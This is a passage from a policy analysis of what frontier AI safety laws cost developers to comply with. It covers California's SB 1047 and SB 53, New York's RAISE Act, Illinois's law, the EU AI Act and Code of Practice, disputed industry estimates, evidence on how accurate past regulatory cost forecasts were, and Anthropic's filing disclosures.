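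On 15 August, three days after the date on the study, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with significant amendments, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The center's affiliated action fund co-sponsored the bill. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*, which quotes a statement made on 16 August, promotes the study without mentioning the amendments and repeats the 32% error.

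### Would moving have helped?

Encina thought companies would find it attractive to move to another American state. That makes sense only if moving would free them from the bill. In a letter to Lofgren on 11 August, Wiener (2024) wrote that moving would not do so, because the duties applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. To avoid those duties, a company would have to give up its customers in California, the world's fifth-largest economy.

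a16z disagreed. It argued that the bill's text did not require any connection with California, and that a state's laws normally apply only within its borders. Developers could therefore avoid the bill by leaving. This is a legal question that no court had to answer, because Newsom vetoed the bill. If Wiener was right, relocation would have saved companies very little, and the greater risk was that they would stop offering some models in California.

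a16z cited Apple, HP and Tesla as evidence that companies do leave California, since they had moved their headquarters or built major facilities in other states. The news reports it cited date from 2020 and 2021, years before SB 1047, and one attributes HP Enterprise's move to saving costs and recruiting staff. The reports show that technology companies will leave California for a strong enough reason, but not that an AI safety law would be one.

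Wiener's evidence was no better. He wrote that predictions of an exodus had "consistently proven false", for instance after California passed its data privacy law. The state's technology industry kept growing, but it might have grown faster without the law. A fair test would compare California with similar places that did not pass such a law.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Anthropic had cautiously approved of SB 1047, but in 2025 it openly endorsed SB 53 because the new bill relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. SB 53 also met several of the requests in Anthropic's July 2024 letter. It gave companies 15 days to report most incidents, did not create a new regulator and left contractors out of its whistleblower protections. Anthropic's change of position is therefore weak evidence that it had come to think SB 1047 was cheap to comply with.

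In its letter on SB 53, reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Anthropic says the bill would formalize what many frontier developers already do, which implies a low incremental cost. But it also says that without the bill, competition could push developers to cut back their safety work. If that happened, the baseline would fall over time, and the law's incremental cost and benefit would both rise, because companies would have to keep paying for work they would otherwise have dropped.

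The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed SB 1047 but softened their position on SB 53, which they and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed only "unless amended". The committee's long extract from their joint letter contains no prediction that companies will leave California and no estimate of the compliance cost. Most of its objections are about particular clauses, which makes them easier to test.

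For example, the groups called it unnecessary to send the state a summary of internal-use risks every three months. If each summary took a researcher on €425,000 a year ten working days, the four summaries would cost about €77,000 a year. A large developer can afford that, and the law also lets it propose another reasonable schedule.

They also objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The fine depends on how serious the violation is, and $1 million is the maximum. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue. A correction period would lower the legal risk further, but it could encourage companies to wait until the state complained.

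The groups objected that SB 53 focused too much on large companies. They argued that small developers can also build dangerous models and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. They had made the same point about SB 1047, and the expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto shared the concern. But extending the full duties to smaller companies would create the burden on startups that investors had warned about in 2024. The industry therefore has no single view of compliance costs. Large developers gain if smaller competitors have the same duties, while investors in startups prefer a high threshold.

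### Relocation and investment after SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so data on relocation and investment can now provide a limited test of these claims. The data can't settle the argument about SB 1047, because the 2024 predictions concerned a law with mandatory audits, a shutdown requirement and liability for catastrophes, and SB 53 has none of these. Even if every developer stayed in California, Encina could still have been right about the earlier bill.

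A company's move does not prove harm from SB 53 either. The law's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where the company is headquartered, so moving may not remove any duties. Taxes, housing costs, electricity prices and the location of data centers can also be reasons to leave. An executive who wants to influence legislators has a reason to blame a law for a move the company had already planned. Internal documents from before the decision would be stronger evidence than a press release.

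Investment totals are just as easy to misread. Encina's figures imply that AI startups worldwide raised about $52 billion in 2023. If a company outside the Bay Area had raised another $10 billion, the Bay Area's share would have fallen from 52.6% to 44%, even with nobody leaving and local startups raising the same amount. The number of deals is less sensitive to a single large investment, but it mostly counts companies too small for SB 53 to cover.

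A better test would follow the few developers that SB 53 covers and compare their hiring, spending and release dates in California with their plans from before the law. With so few companies, though, one merger or one failed model could change the result. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, so neither can be used to estimate what would have happened without one.

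## Adding up the costs of overlapping laws

A developer that sells its models in both the EU and the United States may have to obey the AI Act, SB 53 and several other state laws at once. Obeying them all usually costs less than the sum of their separate costs. For example, a developer can test once whether a model helps people make biological weapons, then report the results to every regulator. But each law also adds some work, because its deadline, report format or definition of risk may differ.

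### What SB 53, RAISE and the Code have in common

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). RAISE now has the same thresholds as SB 53: 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

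The table compares four duties of a large developer under SB 53, the amended RAISE text from the New York State Senate, and the EU's Code of Practice.

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE | EU Code | Can one document satisfy all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Full text, with redactions | Same as SB 53 | A summary is enough, but it covers more risks | Yes, if it covers the Code's longer list of risks |
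| Model report | Public; a system card is enough | Same as SB 53 | Longer report to the AI Office | No, but one can serve both states |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| Outside review | Disclose any | Disclose any | Required, with exceptions | Yes, an evaluation done for the Code can be described in both state reports |

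SB 53 and RAISE require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Code also requires developers to assess risks such as large-scale manipulation, so a framework written for the Code could serve all three. Some developers may still prefer to write two documents so that New York can't enforce their promises to the EU. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for a first failure to follow their own frameworks and up to $3 million for later ones.

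A developer may want to keep parts of its EU model report private, such as the samples of the model's outputs, so it would probably write a shorter public version for the two states. Writing that version costs little compared with the testing, which the developer has to do only once. In the low estimate for the Code, evaluations cost almost five times as much as model reports.

Incident reports need the most separate work because they go to three different authorities on different deadlines. If a developer loses control of a model and someone dies as a result, the developer has 72 hours to tell New York, counted from when it has good reason to believe the incident happened. It has 10 days under the Code and, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains, 15 days from discovery in California. But if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, the Code's two-day deadline comes first.

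Writing an extra incident report costs little, since New York requires only the incident's date, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Most of the cost comes from keeping staff ready to meet the shortest deadline, and one team can do that for every law.

The third state frontier law, which Illinois passed in July 2026, adds a different kind of outside review. From 2028, large developers must pay for an annual independent audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This audit and the Code's outside evaluation can't replace each other, because the auditor checks a company's conduct while the evaluators test a model. If a second state required the same audit, a developer could probably submit the same report to both states.

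### Accepting another regulator's rules

A law can reduce duplicate work by accepting compliance with another law. RAISE does this only for incident reporting. New York's new oversight office may designate a federal reporting rule, and a developer that follows that rule then meets New York's reporting duty too. The developer must still send New York a copy of each report, and breaking the federal rule counts as a violation of RAISE.

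The federal rule also has to be at least roughly as strict as New York's. A 15-day federal deadline would match California's but would probably be too long for New York.

SB 53 has a similar provision. The Illinois version also covers risk mitigation and audits, but Morrison Foerster reads it as accepting only a federal regime that requires independent audits. None of these provisions lets a developer substitute a report filed with the EU or another state. RAISE explicitly adds its duties to those under other laws.

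New York also makes large developers pay for the office, which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The department charges each developer a proportional share of the office's costs, though the act doesn't specify what the shares are based on. Illinois charges developers in a similar way, while California has so far planned to pay for enforcement from public funds.

California's agencies asked for about $2.7 million a year to enforce SB 53. If New York's office cost the same and five developers split it equally, each would pay $540,000 a year. This cost would add up across laws, because payments for New York's regulator don't fund the one in Illinois.

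### A worked example

The total cost of several laws has two parts:

total = shared cost + number of laws × added cost per law

Suppose a developer spends $8 million a year on work that helps it comply with every law, such as testing, security and its framework. Each law adds $1 million for local lawyers, separate reports and a share of the regulator's costs. These amounts are illustrative.

With a shared cost of $8 million and an additional $1 million per law, complying with one law costs $9 million, three cost $11 million, and ten cost $18 million. An analyst who estimated each law separately and added the results would get $90 million for ten laws, five times the correct total, because the sum would include the shared $8 million ten times.

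Now suppose the laws conflict because each requires its own way of testing a model. The developer has to repeat $2 million of the shared work for every law, so the shared cost falls to $6 million and the added cost per law rises to $3 million.

| Number of laws | Separate estimates added up | Work shared | Laws conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| 3 | $27 million | $11 million | $15 million |
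| 10 | $90 million | $18 million | $36 million |

With ten laws, the conflict doubles the cost, even though three-quarters of the original shared work still applies to every law. A worse conflict would arise if one state required a developer to publish something that another state banned it from publishing, because no amount of compliance work would satisfy both. The developer might have to leave one of the markets, which is an indirect cost.

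The current state frontier laws are closer to the case where developers can reuse the same compliance work across states. According to the California State Assembly, SB 53 does not prescribe particular standards for a developer's disclosures. Developers instead explain what they do about catastrophic risks, and they can give the same explanation in every state. Laws that prescribe specific tests are much more likely to conflict.

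That could change, because New York's office can add reporting requirements without a new act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes a Michigan bill with different thresholds, based on how much a developer spends on computing power. Under that bill, a company could be covered in Michigan but not in California or New York.

### Where the patchwork figures come from

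Opponents of state AI laws often call them a patchwork and want Congress to preempt, or override, them. Several of the figures in this debate come from trade groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce published an article by Crenshaw and Richards (2025), and CCIA, a technology trade association, published *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). ACT | The App Association (2025) used a figure from Europe.

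| Figure | Published by | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| 92,000 jobs lost, or up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP | Crenshaw and Richards | A study of Colorado's law on high-risk AI, which covers uses such as hiring and lending |
| Nearly $16,000 a year per small business | Crenshaw and Richards | California's rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions |
| $600 billion gain to the federal budget over ten years | CCIA | Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity |
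| 17.22% of the cost of building an AI system | ACT | The 2021 EU study of high-risk systems |

None of these figures measures what frontier developers spend on compliance.

#### The job losses

The Common Sense Institute, a research group, projected that Colorado's law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs by 2030. The Chamber used the institute's approach and an economic model to estimate the effects of applying Colorado's requirements nationwide. The Chamber's lower estimate assumes that small businesses' AI investment slows by 0.17%. The higher one assumes the law reduces productivity by 1%, so most of the range depends on the productivity assumption.

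Applying Colorado's rules to the whole country also doesn't measure the cost of a patchwork, because companies would face the same rules everywhere. A single federal law with the same content would presumably lead to about the same job losses. The estimate is therefore an argument against strict rules on high-risk AI, whether state or federal.

#### The cost per small business

The $16,000 includes privacy and cybersecurity requirements that would apply to many companies whether or not they use AI. Crenshaw and Richards use it to argue that 29.2 million small businesses outside California face significant costs if they want to operate in every state, and give a local coffee shop as an example. But California's privacy act exempts most businesses that small. Multiplying $16,000 by 29.2 million would give about $467 billion a year, but nearly all of that would be for companies the rules don't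 cover.

#### The $600 billion

CCIA's total consists of $39 billion in savings on federal contracts and $561 billion in extra tax revenue. To calculate the savings, CCIA assumed that preemption would increase AI use among contractors by 20%. It estimated that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive, so productivity would rise by 3%. That would save $39 billion on $1.3 trillion of contracts over ten years.

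For the tax revenue, CCIA took a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It credited the whole increase to preemption and assumed that the government would collect 17.3% of it in taxes. For 2035, the calculation is:

1.5% × $43.9 trillion = about $659 billion in extra GDP

17.3% × $659 billion = $114 billion in extra tax revenue

This assumes that without preemption AI would add nothing to GDP beyond the official baseline forecast. That is inconsistent with the first half of the estimate, where preemption increases AI use by only 20%. If the same 20% applied here, and the gain in GDP rose in proportion to AI use, preemption would account for one-sixth of the gain (0.2 ÷ 1.2). The extra tax revenue would then be about $94 billion instead of $561 billion.

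CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, using data last updated on 10 July that year. California, New York and Illinois all enacted their frontier laws after that date, so the count excludes all three.

#### The 17.22%

ACT used this percentage to argue that state laws could be prohibitively expensive for small businesses, but left out Renda and colleagues' condition that the provider is not already doing any of the required work.

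### The argument over a federal rule

These figures are weak, but that does not refute the case for a single federal rule. A developer usually releases the same model across the country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for everyone. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published by a16z, argues that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. It also argues that many state bills impose costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh the local benefits.

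A federal rule could also prevent conflicts between laws. In the worked example, ten conflicting laws cost $36 million a year, compared with $9 million for one. Developers would have one regulator to consult about what a vague requirement means.

The main reply to concerns about overlapping laws is that few state laws regulate the development of frontier models. By October 2026 only three states had frontier laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute, although a presidential order quoted in a Fortune opinion article (2026) criticizes "50 different regulatory regimes". These laws also bind few companies. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking only three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, from xAI and OpenAI. The real number is probably higher, because many developers don't disclose how much computing power they use.

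Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois law as adding to an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model, since Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two. The common model is the better description of most of the duties, but Illinois adds an audit.

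Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) lists California laws on companion chatbots and on tools for detecting AI-generated content. Because frontier developers also sell consumer products, a company such as OpenAI may have to comply with these laws as well as SB 53. Overriding the chatbot and detection laws would save the company money, but that saving is not evidence that SB 53 is expensive.

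In the same example, suppose a developer follows the EU Code and three state frontier laws, at a cost of $12 million a year. Replacing only the three state laws with one federal law of similar strictness would reduce the cost to $10 million. If the laws conflicted, the cost would fall from $18 million to $12 million. In both cases the developer would still do most of the work, because it would have to comply in Europe.

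#### The federal position in December 2026

No federal law overrides the state frontier laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025 but dropped it. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

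In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan as a cosponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, partly to avoid a patchwork of differing rules. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

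Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), neither the revised bill nor the two other major frontier AI proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. A federal law that left those state laws in place could raise compliance costs. In the worked example, adding a federal law to the Code and three state laws would raise the total from $12 million to $13 million, or from $18 million to $21 million if the laws conflicted.

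## Comparing forecasts with later evidence

Analysts can check a cost forecast only after companies have obeyed the law for some time. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, so the best evidence on how accurate such forecasts are comes from older rules on pollution, workplace safety and personal data.

### Forecasts for environmental and safety rules

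Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared regulators' advance estimates for 28 rules with later studies of the actual costs. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three.

However, estimates of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high for rules from the two main US agencies in the study, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

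An earlier version, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), gives more detail for 25 rules. It counts an estimate as about right if the actual figure was within 25% of it or within the range the regulator gave.

| What the regulator estimated | About right | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
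| Cost per unit | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The abstract of the 1999 version gives six underestimates of total cost, but the paper's results show two. State and foreign agencies made half of the 12 overestimates of unit cost. The EPA and OSHA together overestimated unit cost six times and underestimated it six times.

Estimates of total cost were often too high because the rules achieved less than regulators expected. If a regulator expects 100 plants to install filters and only 60 do, the total cost is 40% lower than forecast even if the estimated cost per plant was exactly right, and the benefits are lower too.

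Errors can also cancel out. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, but 200 plants spend $100,000 each. The total is $20 million either way. An estimate of the AI Act's total cost could be right by accident in the same way, because it multiplies an uncertain cost per system by an uncertain number of systems.

#### Why the estimates were wrong

Companies often found cheaper ways to comply. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting sulfur dioxide under a 1990 US law were as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Scrubbers, which clean a power plant's exhaust, removed about 95% of the sulfur dioxide instead of the expected 80–85%. Operators of some older plants also found they could burn a mixture with 40% low-sulfur coal, although engineers had expected a limit of 5%.

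Other companies saved money by not complying fully. This was the main reason industry spent far less than forecast on OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens. The low spending doesn't prove that regulators exaggerate costs, because some workers didn't get the protection the standard required.

Regulators also overestimated how much sulfur dioxide would be emitted without the 1990 law. The forecasts did not include a cut of about two million tons that railroad deregulation and other unrelated changes would have caused anyway.

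Rules also tend to get cheaper before adoption. A study cited by Harrington and colleagues examined 12 rules and found that all of them had cost-saving changes during drafting. The authors believe that many late changes never reached the final cost estimates, though their evidence is anecdotal. Similarly, Senate staff described the September text of SB 53 but reprinted a fiscal estimate from August.

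More time to adapt doesn't guarantee a lower cost. The EPA's vehicle inspection program started well after its 1992 deadline but still cost much more than the agency had forecast.

#### Limits of the sample

The 25 rules are not a random sample, because a rule could be included only if someone had later studied it in detail. Eight relied on market incentives such as tradable permits, which are rare in US regulation. Regulators overestimated the cost of seven of those eight.

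Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton had a similar problem in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, which covers peer-reviewed research on 13 EPA rules. Only a few of the studies included much information about total cost.

Harrington and colleagues also left out industry's own forecasts, which they expected to be biased. But they describe a 1980 comparison by the consultancy Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which found that EPA forecasts of capital spending ranged from 26% below to 156% above what companies reported. Industry's overestimates were somewhat larger.

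### What the GDPR's assessment left out

Harrington and colleagues compared only direct costs. Research on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, shows how large indirect effects can be. In its 2012 impact assessment, the European Commission expected a single EU law to save companies about €2.3 billion a year in administrative costs by replacing differing national rules. That figure does not cover products that companies withdraw or never launch.

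*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. However, developers everywhere could have European users, so the study had no clear group of unaffected apps for comparison.

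*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares EU companies with similar American ones, using seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider. After the GDPR, the EU companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less data processing than the American ones. The researchers calculated that this was equivalent to a 20% increase in the cost of data.

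Some of the GDPR's effects were short-lived. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had mostly disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted longer in advertising.

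All three studies estimate the law's incremental effect, but none measures compliance spending. They also don't show whether the law was worthwhile. Some of the lost apps may have misused personal data, and storing less data was partly what lawmakers wanted.

### How far this applies to frontier developers

The evidence from older rules doesn't show that estimates for AI laws are too high, or justify cutting them by a fixed share such as half. Harrington and colleagues tested regulators' estimates, and no regulator has published an estimate of what SB 53 or the Code of Practice costs a frontier developer. Most of the figures come from companies, trade groups and advocacy groups, whose estimates may be too high or too low.

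The reasons for past overestimates also apply only partly to frontier AI laws. Developers will probably find cheaper tests, much as power plants found cheaper ways to cut sulfur. But frontier models keep needing harder tests, whereas an emissions limit stays the same until the law changes.

The largest known quantity error so far was an underestimate of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP. That number rose from two in 2023 to 30 by early 2025, so the forecast total would have been far too low even if the cost per model had been exactly right.

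There are also very few frontier developers, so unusually high and low costs are less likely to average out than in an industry with hundreds of plants. If a law covers five developers and one has to rebuild its security from scratch, that company alone could double the average cost.

The GDPR evidence is more relevant to the AI Act's high-risk rules than to SB 53, because the high-risk rules will cover many small companies selling inexpensive software. SB 53's full duties apply only to large developers, so the law is unlikely to drive a third of them out of the market. The comparable risk is that a large developer delays a model or withholds it from a market.

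### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), its proposal to simplify the AI Act, estimates possible savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million. The high-risk rules had not taken effect, so the Commission had no actual costs to measure, and these figures are not an experience-based correction of the 2021 estimates.

The Commission did not carry out a new impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and that there were no real policy options to compare. It relied mainly on its own internal analysis, which in many cases built on the original assessment of the Act. Any error in the 2021 cost estimates could therefore carry over into the estimated savings.

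The Commission received 513 responses to a call for evidence on the wider digital package, and 106 small and medium-sized firms answered a separate questionnaire. But on the high-risk rules, companies could only report what they had spent on preparation or expected to spend.

#### What the savings include

The European Commission's estimate of total savings is hard to reconcile with its parts. In its staff working document, the Commission estimated that ending companies' duty to train staff in AI would save €222.75 million a year. *EU simplification efforts now reach the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Bonini, 2025) gives a saving of at least another €225 million a year from simpler technical documentation for smaller firms. Together these come to at least €447.75 million, more than the top of the Commission's range for the total. The Commission must therefore have used a lower value for at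 least one of them in the total, or counted them differently. The proposal's summary also doesn't specify whether the total is annual.

The savings are measured against the cost of the original Act rather than against having no law, so they are neither a total nor an incremental compliance cost. Subtracting €433.2 million from the 2021 estimates would not give the cost of the amended Act, because those estimates did not include the duty to train staff.

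Only some of the savings come from doing the same work more efficiently. Skiotytė's *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for a European Parliament committee, separates administrative simplification from changes to the safeguards themselves. A shorter form can save a company money with little loss of protection. Dropping a duty altogether saves companies its full cost, but the public loses whatever benefit the duty had.

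Some of the work also moves to public authorities. The Commission estimated that its AI Office would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for its new supervisory tasks and for a program for companies to test AI systems under supervision. It could transfer 15 of these staff from other work. If each of the 53 cost €100,000 a year, enforcement would cost €5.3 million a year. That is more than the €3.7 million a year that public authorities were expected to save from centralized supervision, unless the cost of the new staff was already subtracted from that figure.

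The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) puts the maximum savings from the whole digital package, including changes to data protection and other laws, at €5 billion by 2029. A subheading in Bonini's article credits the €5 billion to the changes to the AI Act, which makes the savings from those changes look larger.

#### What lawmakers adopted

The published savings are for the Commission's November 2025 proposal, so they are not a reliable estimate for the final text. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards, but the adopted amendment sets fixed dates, the first in December 2027. The European Parliament agreed its position on 26 March 2026 and began negotiations the same day, with the last session planned for 28 April, according to the Jacques Delors Centre.

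For a company that had not started preparing, the delay itself saves money. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company would pay €71,400 a year to maintain and audit a new quality management system. Starting 16 months later would save:

€71,400 × 16 ÷ 12 = €95,200

A company that had already hired someone for the job in early 2026 would save much less. The delay may even have cost it money, if it guessed what the standards would be and guessed wrong while preparing.

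### What companies have disclosed

#### Published frameworks

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published its plan on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. The plan covers how Anthropic evaluates risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control of an AI system, and how it would respond to a safety incident.

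A company's SB 53 framework describes its work but not its spending, so it doesn't measure total or incremental cost. It can still help establish a baseline. For example, an analyst could compare the safety policy that Anthropic publishes voluntarily with its SB 53 framework and estimate the cost of only the new commitments.

Even that comparison could mislead. A developer may have added some commitments early because it expected the law, and others later because its models had become more capable.

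#### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned public share sale, lets readers compare compliance costs with a frontier developer's finances. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.286 billion in revenue, spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, and had an operating loss of $693 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

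The illustrative estimate for the Code of Practice was €8.7 million to €47.4 million a year, or about $4.8 million to $25.8 million for half a year at the exchange rate used for that estimate.

| Compared with Anthropic's first half of 2026 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| Computing and infrastructure | 0.05% | 0.29% |
| Operating loss | 0.7% | 3.7% |

These percentages cover the full cost of compliance. They combine an estimated cost with real accounts, so they don't show what Anthropic spent on compliance. But even if the high estimate were ten times too low, compliance would cost less than 2% of revenue.

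That conclusion does not apply to every developer that SB 53 covers in full. Anthropic's revenue was 14 times higher than in the first half of 2025. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the same estimate for the Code would be about 2% to 10% of revenue.

Company accounts are a poor place to look for compliance costs. US securities rules require companies to describe the effects of complying with government regulation if they are material, meaning they would matter to investors. A cost of 0.16% of revenue would probably not qualify. The cost would also be spread across salaries, security and legal fees, and even a separate line for "compliance" would normally show total rather than incremental cost.

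#### The training pause

Anthropic's filing describes one potentially expensive safety decision, which was to wait more than a month before training its next frontier base model while it improved protection against theft of its models and other intellectual property. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) also reports Anthropic's warning that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead.

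The pause could cost far more than any paperwork. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion for Anthropic, or $5.6 billion a month. If the new model would have raised revenue by 5%, a month's delay would lose $280 million in sales, more than five times the high estimate for a year's compliance with the Code.

Whether any of this is a cost of regulation depends on why Anthropic paused. It may have done so because of the Code's security measures or SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, but also because of the models' commercial value. Almazora's account does not attribute the pause to a law. Without evidence that Anthropic would have started training sooner if neither the Code nor SB 53 existed, an analyst should not count the delay as an indirect cost of either.

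Mowshowitz also expects Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for competitors to do the same. If a later law required such evaluators, much of their cost would already be in Anthropic's baseline, but all of it might be new to a competitor.

#### Hiring and surveys

Job advertisements can show which skills companies need and what they pay. They are less useful for measuring the cost of a law, because a person hired to test models for dangerous abilities may spend most of the year on work the company would have done anyway. Counting the full salary gives at best a total cost, rather than the cost added by the law. Developers may also give the work to existing staff, which hiring data would not show.

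Surveys can ask about the baseline, but the answers depend on the wording. A company asked "How much do you spend on AI Act compliance?" may include everything related to the Act. Asking "What would you stop paying for if the Act were repealed?" gets closer to the incremental cost. Until December 2027, surveys about the high-risk rules can mostly measure expectations and preparation. Companies that want a further delay also have a reason to give high numbers.

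### The cost of investigations

Anthropic and OpenAI are also spending money on a US investigation unrelated to compliance with SB 53 or the AI Act. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered each company to hand over documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each order is 50 pages long and that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

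The FTC is using its existing powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. Anthropic expects that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. Lawyers' fees for answering the FTC are a cost of being investigated, which a company may have to pay even if it obeyed every rule. A redesign ordered by the FTC would be a compliance cost, but under consumer protection law rather than a frontier AI law.

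The legal fees alone could match the cost of a year of compliance work. If ten outside lawyers each spent 500 hours on the investigation, at the €250 to €1,600 an hour that companies reported to Renda and colleagues, the fees would be €1.25 million to €8 million. The top of that range is close to the low estimate for the Code. A company that reported "legal and regulatory costs" as one figure could therefore make its frontier safety duties look about twice as expensive as they are.

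### The data that would settle the question

Regulators rarely check their own forecasts. Harrington and colleagues point out that US agencies usually have no legal obligation to do so and no incentive, since the results might embarrass them. Fraas and colleagues found that researchers generally learned more when they had detailed data from individual facilities, such as power plants. For AI laws, the equivalent is cost data from individual developers, broken down by each duty the law imposes.

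| Data | What it would show | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Audited yearly spending on each duty | Total compliance cost | The European Commission or state regulators, possibly with new legal powers |
| Spending on the same work before the law | The baseline | The same bodies, from companies' payroll and project records |
| The number of models and developers covered | How to scale up the cost per company | The AI Office, which providers must notify of models with systemic risk |
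| Planned and actual release dates, with reasons for delays | Indirect cost | A regulator or court with access to internal documents |
| Prices and waiting times for outside evaluations | The cost per evaluation, and any shortage | A survey of evaluators |

One precedent for collecting such data is the US Census Bureau's survey of companies' spending on pollution control, which ran from the 1970s to the 1990s. Its main weakness for this purpose was that it did not break down spending by regulation, so researchers could not tell what any one rule cost. A survey of AI developers would need separate questions about evaluations, security, reports and audits.

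Lawmakers can also order a review in advance. In 1990, Congress required the EPA to assess the costs and benefits of the first 20 years of the Clean Air Act. The EU's regular evaluations of the AI Act already cover its efficiency, so the Commission could ask providers for their costs as part of them. New York's oversight office can add reporting requirements and could use that power to ask for costs, although developers might dispute whether it covers their spending. California's legislature could add a cost report to SB 53, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could ask listed developers for more detail on their costs.

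Auditors could check salaries and invoices, but they could not observe what a developer would have spent without the law. It is also difficult to divide the cost of work that meets more than one law's requirements, because each regulator could claim that its own law adds almost no cost.

Confidentiality is harder to protect with so few companies. If a regulator published the average spending of two developers, each could work out the other's figure from the average and its own spending. The regulator could publish ranges instead, or let independent researchers study the figures under a confidentiality agreement.
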